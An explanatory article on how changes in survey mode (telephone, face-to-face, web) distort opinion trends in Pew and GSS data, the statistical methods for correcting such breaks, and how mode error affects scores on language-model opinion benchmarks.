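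Pew Research Center's *Comparing results across Religious Landscape Studies* explains how the staff then rated each repeated question. Questions rated green can safely be compared with 2007 and 2014, those rated yellow need caution, and those rated red can't be compared. The next table gives an example of each.

| Rating | Question | Telephone bridge compared with main survey |
|---|---|---|
| Green | How often people pray | "Daily" 3 points higher |
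| Yellow | Whether society should accept or discourage homosexuality | "Accept" within 1 point, "discourage" 7 points lower |
| Red | Whether the growing number of immigrants is a change for the better or worse | "Worse" 15 points lower |

The yellow rating often means that only some of a question's answers are comparable with earlier years. Telephone respondents could say they didn't know whether society should accept homosexuality, and the share without an answer was seven points higher by telephone than in the main survey. The share who said "discourage" was lower by almost the same amount. Pew therefore compares only the "accept" share with earlier years.

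Combining two answers on abortion reduced the difference between survey modes. "Legal in all cases" was three points less common by telephone and "legal in most cases" was five points more common, so the combined share differed by only two points.

A red rating can have causes other than embarrassment. The share of people who neither identified with a party nor leaned towards one was 14 points higher by telephone, largely because more people said they didn't know or declined to answer. Household income is rated red because of inflation, and the question on the size of government is rated red because the question before it affected people's answers.

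Pew Research Center did not apply a fixed cut-off when rating the questions. Telephone respondents were six points more likely to call religion very important, and Pew rated that question yellow, partly because its other recent surveys also suggested that the question's place in the questionnaire had affected the answers. Pew rated prayer green partly because the 2021 comparison had found little difference. The bridge study has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the three-point gap in daily prayer may be due to chance, but the study is too small to rule out a real effect of that size. A green rating is therefore good enough for studying a large decline in prayer, but not a change of two or three points.

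Attendance at religious services is rated red. In 2014, 50 percent of adults said they attended at least monthly, compared with 33 percent in 2023–24. Pew Research Center cautions in *Religious attendance and congregational involvement* that this drop does not necessarily reflect a real change in behaviour. The survey mode had changed, and the new survey also split the question, asking separately about attending in person and about watching online or on television.

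But attendance had been falling before the switch. The share of telephone respondents who attended at least monthly fell from 54 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2014 and 45 percent in 2018–19.

The 2021 comparison can be used to estimate how much of the 17-point drop was real. By telephone, monthly attendance fell from 50 percent in 2014 to 43 percent in 2019–20, which looks like a real decline of seven points. Switching from telephone to web and paper in 2020 lowered the figure by another ten points, to 33 percent. It was again 33 percent in the 2023–24 survey, also conducted mostly on web and paper. By this estimate, more than half the apparent fall came from the change in method, and attendance did not fall further after 2020. The estimate is rough because the question was not identical throughout and the telephone samples may also have changed.

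That last possibility is a serious weakness of bridge studies. In 2023, the response rate was 7.0 percent for mobile numbers and 1.9 percent for landlines. Pew Research Center found that the people who took part lived in unusually small households and had fewer children. Pew's 2014 telephone survey and its new main survey both matched census figures on household size, but the bridge study did not. An analyst relying only on the bridge study would have adjusted a trend that was already right. Pew concluded that adults in larger households had become less willing to answer telephone polls, and rated the question green.

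No census records opinions about immigration, so the 15-point gap can't be checked in the same way. Pew suspects that some people avoid criticising immigration when they talk to an interviewer. The 2019 results support that explanation, since Republicans were much more guarded by telephone. But the few people who still answer calls from unknown numbers may also think differently about immigration from those who answered in 2014. If so, the bridge study overstates or understates how much the older telephone figures differ from what a web survey would have found at the time.

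### Two orders of contact on the GSS

The GSS switched abruptly to the web in 2021, when measures of religious belief fell sharply. For 2022, NORC designed an experiment to help connect the 2021 survey with earlier and later ones. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes how NORC randomly assigned households to one of two sequences. In one, an interviewer visited first, and people who did not respond could then use the web. In the other, NORC first invited people to fill out a web questionnaire and later sent interviewers to about a fifth of the households that had not responded.

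| | Face to face first | Web first |
|---|---|---|
| Households sampled | 3,844 | 11,168 |
| Completed surveys | 1,540 | 2,004 |
| Completed face to face (%) | 62 | 31 |
| Completed on the web (%) | 28 | 60 |
| Weighted response rate (%) | 49.9 | 50.8 |

The remaining respondents answered by telephone or used more than one mode.

The two sequences produced very similar results. Wells and colleagues compared 614 answer options from 177 questions, and fewer than 4 percent differed significantly, about what one would expect by chance. When they counted only the people who had answered in the first mode offered, 30 percent differed significantly, some by more than ten points. An interview in the other sequence cost about 50 percent more than one in the web-first sequence.

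This agreement is good news for anyone deciding which mode to offer first, but it is weak evidence that survey mode has little effect on answers. NORC followed up only about one in five of the households that had ignored the web invitation, so the weights count each resulting interview about five times. The 619 face-to-face interviews in the web-first group therefore count as roughly 3,100, compared with 1,208 web questionnaires, which make up about 28 percent of the weighted total. In the other group, with 954 face-to-face interviews and 428 web questionnaires, the web share is 31 percent. These figures are approximate because the final weights include other adjustments. But groups with nearly the same mix of modes would agree even if people answered very differently on the web.

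Comparing only the people who answered in the first mode they were offered mixes measurement effects with selection effects, so the 30 percent includes both, even after weighting. NORC assigned the sequences at random, but households decided whether to respond to the first offer. Those who answered the early web invitation were more often white, married and college-educated than those who agreed to an early interview.

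It is even less safe to compare everyone who finished on the web with everyone who finished face to face. A web respondent might have replied to the first letter or resisted an interviewer's requests for weeks. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* adds that people in different modes may have received different incentives, and cautions that differences between modes are "not true 'mode effects'".

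Analysts can't always solve the problem by adding survey mode to a statistical model, either. Wright and colleagues give the example of a survey in which old people and people with poor computer skills tend to choose an in-person interview. Among the people interviewed, those who are good with computers are more likely to be old, because they must have had some other reason to choose an interview. Age and computer skills can then seem related in a way that they aren't in the population.

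Unlike Pew's bridge study, the GSS experiment also had no group that received only the old method. The group that interviewers visited first comes closest, but more than a quarter of its members answered on the web. Before the pandemic, they would have answered an interviewer or not at all.

### Which GSS questions seem sensitive to mode

To help GSS users identify questions affected by survey mode, NORC reviewed 163 variables from the 2022 survey. For each possible answer, it estimated how much more or less likely people were to give it in one mode than another, controlling for demographic characteristics and the sequence of contact. It labelled a variable "likely mode sensitive" if the difference for at least one answer remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It labelled other variables that raised concerns "requires further investigation" and the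 rest "less likely to be mode sensitive".

The first list has 23 variables and the second has 21. The likely sensitive ones include:

- confidence in Congress, medicine and education
- the ideal number of children
- whether a racist should be allowed to speak in public
- when a police officer may hit someone
- party identification
- whether people voted in 2016 and 2020

NORC considered general happiness, belief in God, and support for the death penalty, gun permits and same-sex marriage less likely to be sensitive. This is fairly convincing for happiness, because Pew also rated its happiness question green and found no difference in its 2014 experiment.

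The evidence on prayer is less clear. Pew rated prayer green, but NORC wants further investigation because web respondents reported much less religious activity and belief. Pew compared web and paper answers with telephone interviews, while the GSS compared web answers with in-person interviews, where the interviewer may have more influence. The web option may also have attracted people who were less religious to the GSS.

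The review's list of likely sensitive questions includes the version of the welfare question that asks about spending on "assistance to the poor", but not the version that asks about spending on "welfare". An analyst might therefore find a break in 2021 or 2022 in the trend for one version but not the other. On several spending questions in the review, web respondents were more likely to choose an extreme answer, such as "too little" or "too much", and less likely to choose the neutral one.

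Survey mode may also affect answers to the "welfare" version. If half the sample heard each version, about 800 people answered it in each main mode. A real difference of five points would then be only about two standard errors, too small to survive a strict correction for many tests. "Welfare" may have just missed the threshold that the other version just passed.

The voting results suggest that selection also matters. Web respondents reported higher turnout, even though talking to an interviewer should, if anything, encourage people to claim that they voted. Politically engaged people may have been more willing to fill in a web questionnaire, and controlling for age and education would only partly remove that difference.

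Party identification differed by survey mode in both programmes, but in opposite directions. On the GSS, web respondents were more likely to be independents who lean towards neither party. In Pew's surveys, telephone respondents were more likely to have no party leaning. They could say "I don't know", an answer that the web and paper questionnaires didn't offer. These opposite results make it risky to apply a correction from one survey to another, even for the same topic and a similar change of mode.

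NORC also left out "don't know" answers, refusals and skipped questions when it tested for differences. Web respondents skipped or declined to answer fewer of the spending questions but more of the voting questions. In Pew's surveys, item nonresponse explains much of the difference between modes. A GSS question could therefore pass NORC's review even though its published trend has shifted, if that trend includes people without an opinion.

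### The same design again in 2024

The 2024 GSS ran from April to December and repeated the experiment, with 1,511 respondents in the interviewer-first group and 1,798 in the web-first group, according to *modesequence*, the page documenting this GSS variable. NORC also continued its web experiments with grids and with answers that interviewers had never read aloud. It left the conclusions of its report on the two sequences unchanged when it added the 2024 results.

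A change between 2022 and 2024 is much less likely to be an artefact than one between 2018 and 2022, because the 2024 survey repeated the 2022 design, with similar modes, sequences and proportions of people in each sequence.

NORC still asks authors who make comparisons with earlier decades to include its warning about the new methods. Its longer suggested statement tells researchers to take "extra care" that their analysis reflects actual changes in opinion. It also advises them to use the whole sample, because the official weights aren't designed for analyzing only the people who answered in one mode. Some researchers have built such weights anyway. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* reports that, with these weights, face-to-face and telephone answers were closer than web answers to the 2016–2018 results on 70 percent of 143 attitude questions.

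## Statistical corrections for a change of method

A person may give one answer to an interviewer and a different one on a web form. Statisticians call these potential answers, and the difference between them is the measurement effect. A survey usually records only one of the two, so researchers have to estimate the other. Many of the methods for repairing a broken trend are different ways of making that estimate.

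### The missing answer

In an invented survey, some people spoke to an interviewer and others chose the web. The table gives the share of each group who would say yes in each mode.

| | Yes to an interviewer (%) | Yes on the web (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who spoke to an interviewer | 60 | 54 (unseen) |
| People who used the web | 52 (unseen) | 46 |

The observed mode difference is 14 points, and it has two parts:

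**mode difference = measurement effect + selection effect**

**46 − 60 = (46 − 52) + (52 − 60)**

Answering on the web lowered the web users' figure by six points, from 52 to 46. Even with an interviewer, they would have been eight points below the other group's 60. But the analyst sees only the 46 and the 60. The whole 14-point difference would be a measurement effect if the web users' figure with an interviewer were 60, and a selection effect if it were 46. Vannieuwenhuyze and Loosveldt (2013), in *Evaluating Relative Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Surveys*, warn that the two effects may be completely confounded, so an analyst needs a further assumption to separate them.

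With random assignment and full response, the interviewed group's figure can replace the missing one. The other methods need stronger assumptions.

### Regression and matching

When people have chosen their own mode, analysts often compare those with similar backgrounds. In matching, they pair each web respondent with an interviewed person of the same age, education and so on. In regression, they fit an equation:

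**answer = effect of background traits + γ × mode + error**

Mode is 0 for the method chosen as the standard and 1 for the other. The analyst subtracts γ (gamma), the estimated measurement effect, from answers given in the other mode. Both techniques assume that people with the same recorded traits would, on average, answer alike in any given mode, whichever mode they actually used.

Suppose 57 percent of interviewed people who resemble the web users in age and education say yes. The analyst will use 57 in place of the missing 52, and so attribute 3 points of the difference to selection and 11 to measurement, when the true figures are 8 and 6. The error arises because the analyst has adjusted for age and education but not for whatever else made people choose the web.

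Asking more background questions may not help. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025) point out in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* that controlling for common causes can't solve the problem if the thing being measured affects the choice of mode. For example, heavy drinkers may choose a web form to avoid discussing their drinking with an interviewer. Controlling for mode can also create a false relationship, as in Wright and colleagues' example of age and computer skills.

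### Imputing the other answer

Multiple imputation treats the answer a person would have given in the other mode as missing data. *Handling survey mode effects* (Silverwood, Wright and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a mental health questionnaire that some people answered by telephone and others on the web. The analyst deletes the telephone scores, then uses the web respondents to build a model that predicts the score from gender, social class, health, education and cognitive ability. The model fills in the deleted scores several times, with random variation to reflect the uncertainty in its predictions. One person who scored 9 by telephone gets 11 in one round and 5 in another. The analyst then combines the results from all the rounds.

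This method discards real answers, which Tomova and colleagues call arguably wasteful, and it relies on essentially the same assumption as regression. Tyler and Iyengar's imputed 2020 ANES figure was more secure in one respect, because they had earlier interviews with the people whose answers they were predicting.

Kolenikov and Kennedy, in *Mode Effect Analysis and Adjustment in a Split-Sample Mixed-Mode Web/CATI Survey* (CATI is computer-assisted telephone interviewing), developed a version that keeps some of the information in the original answer. They assume that people say yes when their inclination to say yes is above a threshold, and that a telephone interview raises or lowers everybody's inclination by the same amount. A computer draws a plausible inclination for each telephone respondent, given that person's answer, and then removes the telephone effect. If the interview had raised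 inclinations, a firm yes stays a yes, but a marginal one may become a no. Repeating this 20 times shows how much the result varies.

They compared this method with two kinds of regression. Linear regression subtracts the average telephone effect from the telephone answers. Logistic regression replaces each person's answer with the predicted probability that they would say yes on the web.

The data came from the second round of the Portraits of American Life Study, a long survey about religion and politics, in 2012. The researchers randomly assigned 13 percent of the sample to telephone interviews and invited the rest to answer on the web, with a telephone follow-up. Answers to 19 of the 297 questions differed significantly between modes.

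The clearest difference was that more telephone respondents had grey or white hair, which an interviewer is unlikely to have caused. Only 22 percent of the telephone group were under 40, compared with 44 percent of the web group, so the groups were no longer alike despite random assignment. This may be because Kolenikov and Kennedy had to exclude 72 people from the telephone group who eventually answered on the web, leaving only 93 in that group.

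Three of the 19 questions had too few complete answers to analyse further. For four of the other 16, telephone and web respondents' answers still differed after controlling for demographic characteristics. Telephone respondents reported more close friends, more help to family and neighbours, and fewer financial crises. Kolenikov and Kennedy assumed that the web answers were more accurate and corrected the telephone ones. The table shows the three yes-or-no questions, with standard errors in brackets.

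| Said yes (%) | Helped family | Helped neighbours | Had a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to telephone | 92.6 (2.7) | 59.8 (6.4) | 14.2 (4.6) |
| Answered on the web | 76.2 (1.9) | 36.0 (2.5) | 34.9 (2.7) |
| Everyone, uncorrected | 77.1 (1.6) | 38.8 (2.0) | 32.9 (2.3) |
| Everyone, linear regression | 74.4 (1.9) | 35.4 (2.5) | 35.3 (2.7) |
| Everyone, logistic regression | 76.4 (1.8) | 36.6 (2.3) | 35.0 (2.5) |
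| Everyone, new imputation method | 74.4 (1.8) | 35.7 (2.1) | 35.2 (2.5) |

The two modes differed by 16 to 24 points, but the corrections moved the overall figures by less than four because only about one respondent in six answered by telephone. Every correction increased the standard error.

Kolenikov and Kennedy preferred their imputation method, which left the web answers unchanged and gave results close to those of linear regression, mostly with smaller standard errors. Logistic regression pulled group estimates towards the overall average, probably too far. But even the preferred method made estimates for the small telephone group much less certain. For the question on helping family, that group's standard error rose from 2.7 to 9.1 points.

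### Borrowing an estimate from elsewhere

If nobody knows why people chose their mode, an analyst can take the size of the measurement effect from a randomised experiment and test whether an effect of that size would change the conclusion. This method, a form of quantitative bias analysis, avoids modelling the choice of mode but assumes that the effect is about the same in the experiment and the survey being analysed.

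Silverwood and colleagues examine whether survey mode could explain a finding from Next Steps, an English cohort study, that women were 1.57 times as likely as men to report depression. Women were more likely to answer on the web (90 percent, compared with 83 percent of men), and earlier research had found that web respondents were 1.23 times as likely to report depression. If the web form detected every case, the other modes would detect about 81 percent. The survey would then pick up 98 percent of cases among women and 97 percent among men, so survey mode could produce a ratio of only about 1.02 and can't explain most of the difference between men and women.

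### Changing the weight of each mode

Another approach adjusts the weight given to each mode's respondents and leaves their answers unchanged. Standard weighting treats web and paper respondents alike, even though different kinds of people respond in each mode. *An Adaptive Mode Adjustment for Multimode Household Surveys* (Brick, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses a measure of imbalance to help decide how far to adjust the weights. In two surveys that offered the web first and paper later, the method appeared to reduce bias while only slightly increasing the variance of the estimates.

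For example, suppose 700 people answer on the web, 40 percent of whom are religious, and 300 answer on paper, 60 percent of whom are religious. The combined figure is 46 percent. If the paper respondents are more like the people who didn't respond than the web respondents are, the analyst might count each paper respondent one and a half times, which raises the figure to about 48 percent. Like other weighting, this can correct for who took part but not for how they answered.

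### A level shift in the series

A long series provides another way to estimate what would have happened without the redesign. Van den Brakel and Roels adapted a model that Harvey and Durbin had used in 1986 to study how seat belt laws affected British road casualties. In simplified form:

**survey estimate = trend + seasonal pattern + δ × new method + random error**

"New method" is 0 before the redesign and 1 afterwards, so δ (delta) is the sudden jump that the trend and the seasons don't explain. It combines the measurement and selection effects, which the model can't separate. The model estimates only the difference between the two methods' biases, not the bias of either one. It also assumes that public opinion kept following its earlier pattern when the method changed.

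Statistics Netherlands tested this model on its monthly consumer survey, which moved in 2017 from telephone interviews to a web questionnaire with telephone follow-up. It ran both versions for three months, with about 1,000 respondents a month in each. Van den Brakel, Krieg and Smeets (2025), in *Estimating monthly indicators for Consumer Confidence using Structural Time Series Models*, report three estimates of how much the redesign raised the share of respondents who thought the economy had improved.

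| Evidence | Estimated jump (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel surveys only | 11.4 | 1.3 |
| Time series only | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Both | 11.2 | 1.1 |

The close agreement is encouraging, although the time series alone gave a much less precise estimate. The jump partly reflects a change in question format as well as survey mode. Interviewers used to ask first whether things were better, worse or the same, while the new questionnaire showed "a little better" from the start. The parallel surveys found a 4.7-point drop in positive answers to the only question whose format hadn't changed, which asked whether it was a good time for major purchases.

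The model works less well when a redesign coincides with a real shock. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) uses the global financial crisis as an example. If confidence collapses in the month the questionnaire changes, the model may attribute the collapse to the new questionnaire. The GSS redesign of 2021 had the same problem. A related series that kept its method can help, as Gallup's series did for the Journal's poll.

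The GSS also has too few observations. In the monthly Dutch consumer survey, the time-series estimate took about six months of new data to stabilize. The GSS normally runs every two years, so six surveys would take about a decade, and its design changed again after the first.

### Separate weights for GSS modes

*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* instead presents weights meant to continue the interviewer series with the interviews that NORC still conducts. One set of weights for 2022 and 2024 makes the face-to-face and telephone respondents match the demographic totals of the whole GSS sample, and a second set does the same for web respondents. NORC has listed such weights among the tools it might develop, along with imputation and new weights for the full sample.

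The interviewer results were usually closer to the 2016–2018 surveys. This pattern varied by subject and persisted after demographic adjustment, so demographic differences between the groups don't fully explain the differences between modes.

But being closer to the old results doesn't make a figure more accurate. If opinion changed during the pandemic, the web figure could be further from the 2018 result because it is more accurate. The weighting also works only if, among people with the same demographic characteristics, choice of mode was unrelated to opinion, which is doubtful for subjects such as religion.

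### Testing whether questions work the same way

When several questions measure the same attitude, researchers can test whether their relation to it depends on the mode. They usually start from this equation for each question:

**recorded answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error**

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose attitude score is zero, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises when the attitude score rises by one point. If both are the same in two modes, the question relates to the attitude in the same way in each, which psychologists call measurement invariance.

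Suppose religiosity runs from 0 to 10, and one question in a religion scale asks about attendance at services. The table shows the average answer given to an interviewer and in two possible web versions.

| Religiosity | Interviewer (1 + 0.8 × religiosity) | Web, lower intercept (0.8 × religiosity) | Web, lower loading (1 + 0.6 × religiosity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
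| 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

If the intercept is one point lower on the web but the loading is the same, everyone's answer falls by one point. Researchers can still study how attendance relates to age within each mode, because the differences between people are unchanged. But if they compare the average before and after a switch to the web, they will find a decline in religiosity that didn't happen.

With a lower loading but the same intercept, the web answer falls by two points for the most religious people and not at all for the least religious. The average again drops although nobody has changed, and the size of the drop depends on how religious the population is. Comparing averages therefore requires equal loadings and equal intercepts.

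To test for this, researchers first let loadings and intercepts differ between modes. They then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and check at each step whether the model fits noticeably worse. People who choose the web can be less religious without causing the test to fail, because a difference in religiosity doesn't change how religiosity relates to the answers. In Pew's 2021 comparison, telephone respondents reported attending services more often but praying about as often. If the groups were equally religious, a pattern like this would lead to unequal intercepts.

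The test can miss a bias that affects all the questions together. If an interviewer makes people exaggerate their prayer, attendance and belief in proportion to how strongly each question reflects religiosity, the exaggeration will appear in the model as greater religiosity among the people interviewed. The test therefore needs at least some questions that people answer the same way in both modes. It also can't check a measure that consists of a single question, such as whether marijuana should be legal, and surveys measure many of the best-known trends with just one question.

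### What a correction costs in precision

An estimated correction has its own sampling error. Take a bridge study of 1,519 people, the size of Pew's, and suppose its design effect is 1.5, which means that weighting and the sample design have increased the variance by half. The bridge study is then only as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,013 people (1,519/1.5). For an answer that 50 percent give, the margin of error is:

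**1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,013) = 0.031, or 3.1 points**

Even if the new survey is large enough to have negligible error, a measured gap of two points between the methods could reflect a true gap of anywhere from about −1 to 5 points. The bridge study therefore can't show that a small gap is zero. It would need about 14,400 interviews to reduce the margin of error to one point.

The uncertainty grows as analysts combine more surveys. In the next table, every survey has 1,519 respondents and the same design effect.

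| Estimate | Surveys needed | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The result of one survey | 1 | 3.1 |
| Change between two surveys with the same method | 2 | 4.4 |
| An old result converted to the new method | 3 | 5.3 |
| Change from an old survey to a later one with the new method | 4 | 6.2 |

The last row needs four surveys because the analyst subtracts the gap between the two bridge-year surveys from the change between the old and later results. The corrected change includes the sampling error of all four, so a corrected fall of five points would not be statistically significant, even though each survey on its own looks reasonably precise.

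Correcting a small gap can add more error than it removes. If the true gap is one point, the uncorrected series is off by one point. A correction based on this bridge study has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the corrected series would typically be further off. A correction reduces the expected squared error only if the true gap is larger than the correction's standard error, and the true gap is unknown.

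Official statisticians face the same problem on a larger scale. Before redesigning its labour force survey, the Australian Bureau of Statistics wanted to be sure it could detect a shift of 2.5 percent in the number of unemployed people. Van den Brakel and colleagues report that this would have required running the old and new surveys in parallel, both at full size, for 18 months.

### Corrections that vary over time or between groups

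Most corrections assume that the gap measured in the year of the switch also applied in earlier years. In an invented series, the gap between interviewer and web answers grew from two points to eight, but the bridge study, run in the year of the switch, measured only the eight-point gap.

| | Earlier year (%) | Year of the switch (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Web | 58 (unknown) | 47 | −11 |
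| Interviewer, minus eight points | 52 | 47 | −5 |

The corrected series has no visible break, but it falls by five points, whereas web respondents' answers would have fallen by 11. Subtracting a constant from the old figures changes their level but not their slope, so the corrected series keeps the trend that interviewers measured.

Van den Brakel and colleagues consider it often unrealistic to assume that the gap between two methods stays constant over long periods. A cautious agency can publish the size of the jump and leave the old series unadjusted, but each data user then has to decide how to join the two series. An agency can also keep repeating the bridge study. Statistics Netherlands did this for the Dutch crime survey, running the old and new designs together every year from 2008 to 2012. Repeating the study can show whether the gap changes after a switch, but not how large it was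 decades earlier.

Analysts can let the correction depend on the level of the answer. The same ten points that seem reasonable when 50 percent agree would turn an old figure of 5 percent into −5 percent. In the Dutch consumer survey, van den Brakel and colleagues therefore scaled the correction for each percentage *p*:

**correction = measured gap × *p*(100 − *p*) / value of *p*(100 − *p*) during the parallel run**

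If the gap was ten points when *p* was 50, the correction is 6.4 points at 20 percent and 1.9 points at 5 percent. This usually keeps the results between 0 and 100, but the formula is still an assumption about how the gap behaved in the past. Van den Brakel and colleagues could also have let δ vary over time, but they warn that the model might then fail to distinguish a changing gap from a changing trend.

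A constant correction also fails when survey mode affects groups differently. On Pew's 2019 question about newcomers, the online figure was eight points higher than the telephone figure overall, but 13 points higher among Republicans and five among Democrats. Adding eight points to everyone's telephone figure would leave the gap between the parties at 39 points, although the online survey found 47. Joining the corrected telephone series to the online one would then show an eight-point rise in polarization that came entirely from the correction.

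Separate corrections for each party would avoid that error, but they are less precise. For a third of the 1,519 people in the bridge study, the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 5.3 points. Statistics Netherlands had this problem when it redesigned its crime survey in 2008, because it publishes results for 25 police regions. About 6,500 people answered the new version, or roughly 260 per region. That was enough if the redesign had the same effect everywhere, but the statisticians didn't want to assume that. They estimated the jump separately for each region, using a model that predicted the region's result under the new design partly from its result in the much larger regular survey.

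## Opinion surveys as benchmarks and training targets for language models

Language model researchers often treat one survey's result as the right answer and score a model by how closely it matches. A constant survey error cancels out of a trend, but it remains in a single result and so affects the model's score. If the survey mode has pushed that result ten points too high, a model that describes the public correctly will score lower than one that reproduces the error.

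Such a test is called an opinion benchmark. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, both from 2023, as widely used examples.

### How a questionnaire becomes a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could use the probability of each answer letter. They treated a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.7 as a population in which 70 percent chose A. They then compared the models' probabilities with the weighted answers of the whole panel and of 60 demographic groups.

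Survey answers usually have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a near miss should cost less than a wide one. The Wasserstein distance allows for this. It is the smallest amount of movement along the scale that turns one set of answers into the other. For each question,

**score = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)**

where N is the number of answer options. On a four-option question, a model that puts 10 percent of its answers one step away from where the public puts them loses 0.033 (0.10/3). If those answers are at the wrong end of the scale, it loses 0.10. The overall score is the average over all questions.

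Even the least typical of the 60 groups matched the American public better than any of the nine models did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues described their questions as a way to understand models and warned developers not to optimise for them indiscriminately.

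Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey to make GlobalOpinionQA. They scored a model from the AI company Anthropic against each country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

**Jensen–Shannon distance = √(½ D(model, M) + ½ D(survey, M))**

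Here M is the average of the model's and the survey's answers, and D(p, m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all the options. This measure ignores the order of the answers, so confusing "agree" with "agree strongly" counts as much as confusing it with "disagree strongly". The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

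### A telephone result scored against a web result

In 2019, 60 percent of Pew's telephone respondents and 70 percent of its online respondents said the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests. Suppose everyone else in each survey chose the opposite statement, and a model reproduces the telephone figure exactly. Turning the model's 60/40 split into the web survey's 70/30 requires moving 10 percent of the answers by one step. With two options, N − 1 is 1, so the model scores 0.90 against the web survey. It scores between 0.91 and 0.93 by GlobalOpinionQA's formula, depending on the base of the logarithm.

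A loss of 0.10 is large for OpinionQA. The next table gives the published scores of six of the nine models against three groups of Americans.

| Model | Very liberal | Moderate | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.791 | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| j1-jumbo | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| j1-grande | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| davinci | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
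| text-davinci-003 | 0.711 | 0.705 | 0.661 |

Among moderates, the average scores of the best and worst of the nine models differ by 0.117. A ten-point difference between survey modes can lower a model's score on a single question by almost as much.

Most questions differ less, and the median difference in Pew's 2014 experiment was five points. If every question shifted by that much, a model that matched telephone answers perfectly would lose 0.05 on two-option questions and about 0.017 on four-option questions where people moved by only one step. The loss is more than the 0.008 gap between ada and j1-jumbo but far less than the gap between ada and text-davinci-003.

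A difference between survey modes doesn't always change how models rank. If 60 percent of respondents choose an answer by telephone and 70 percent do on the web, a model that gives 30 percent scores 0.10 higher than one that gives 20 percent, whichever survey is used. But a model that gives 62 percent scores higher than one that gives 72 percent against the telephone survey (0.98 to 0.88) and lower against the web survey (0.92 to 0.98). With two answer options, the order flips only when the midpoint between the two models' answers lies between the two survey results. This will happen more often as models get closer to the surveys, so survey mode matters most for comparing good models.

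### Newer benchmarks and current models

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, the European Social Survey and several sets of moral dilemmas and psychological tests. Their score is stricter, because a model gets no credit for an answer that is no better than spreading people equally over the options:

**score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to survey / distance from equal shares to survey)**

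The distance here is the total variation distance, the share of answers one would have to change to make the two sets match. In the example, a model that perfectly copies the telephone result is 0.10 from the web result, and equal shares are 0.20 from it, so the model scores 50 out of 100. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, which keeps a single evenly split question from dominating.

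The best of the 45 models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Ten models did worse than a baseline that gives every answer option an equal share. The models lost the most accuracy when answering for groups defined by how religious they are. The survey data are also weakest for these groups, because people report more churchgoing when an interviewer asks, so survey mode affects who counts as a frequent churchgoer.

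*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compares two ways of using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict how demographic groups answered 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. In one, the model played an individual member of a group 20 times. In the other, it directly estimated the percentage of the group that would choose each answer. The direct estimates were closer to the survey results by an average of 0.107 on a normalised Wasserstein scale, mainly because the simulated individuals' answers were too similar to each other.

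Gong and colleagues give rising nonresponse as a reason to look beyond polls, but they don't count it as a possible source of error in the survey they use as their standard. That error could be substantial. With demographic weights alone, the 2024 edition of the same study underestimated Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by 7.5 points. Their finding about the two methods probably still holds, since simulated people who nearly all agree would be a poor match for any survey.

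*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the survey process, including interviews. It trained three open models on transcripts and on 411,174 records from Pew's panel, the European Social Survey and two Chinese surveys, then on specific tasks. The trained models predicted interviewees' attitudes correctly 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with at most 45 percent for general-purpose models. The benefit for groups was less clear. Compared with giving the same models only a few examples in the prompt, training reduced the Wasserstein distance from the real spread of attitudes for one model (from 0.302 to 0.297) but increased it for the other two (from 0.447 to 0.458 and from 0.372 to 0.385).

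The most recent results come from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, who tested 16 models, including the strongest public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. They express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally informative:

**worth in respondents = V / G**

V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the model's squared error, both summed over the answer options and averaged over questions. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended, they were worth between 7 and 49. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best on both sets.

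If every question were like the one about powerful interests, a model that reproduced the telephone results perfectly would be only as accurate as a sample of 21 respondents when scored against the web results (0.42/0.02), slightly below Claude Fable 5.2's score. If the gap between the telephone and web results were five points, the figure would be 84. Survey mode therefore isn't the main reason that most current models score low, but it limits how much their scores can improve. On half of the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was already as accurate as a sample of at least 59 people. For a question that splits 60/40, that means an error of about six points or less, similar to the typical mode difference in Pew's experiment.

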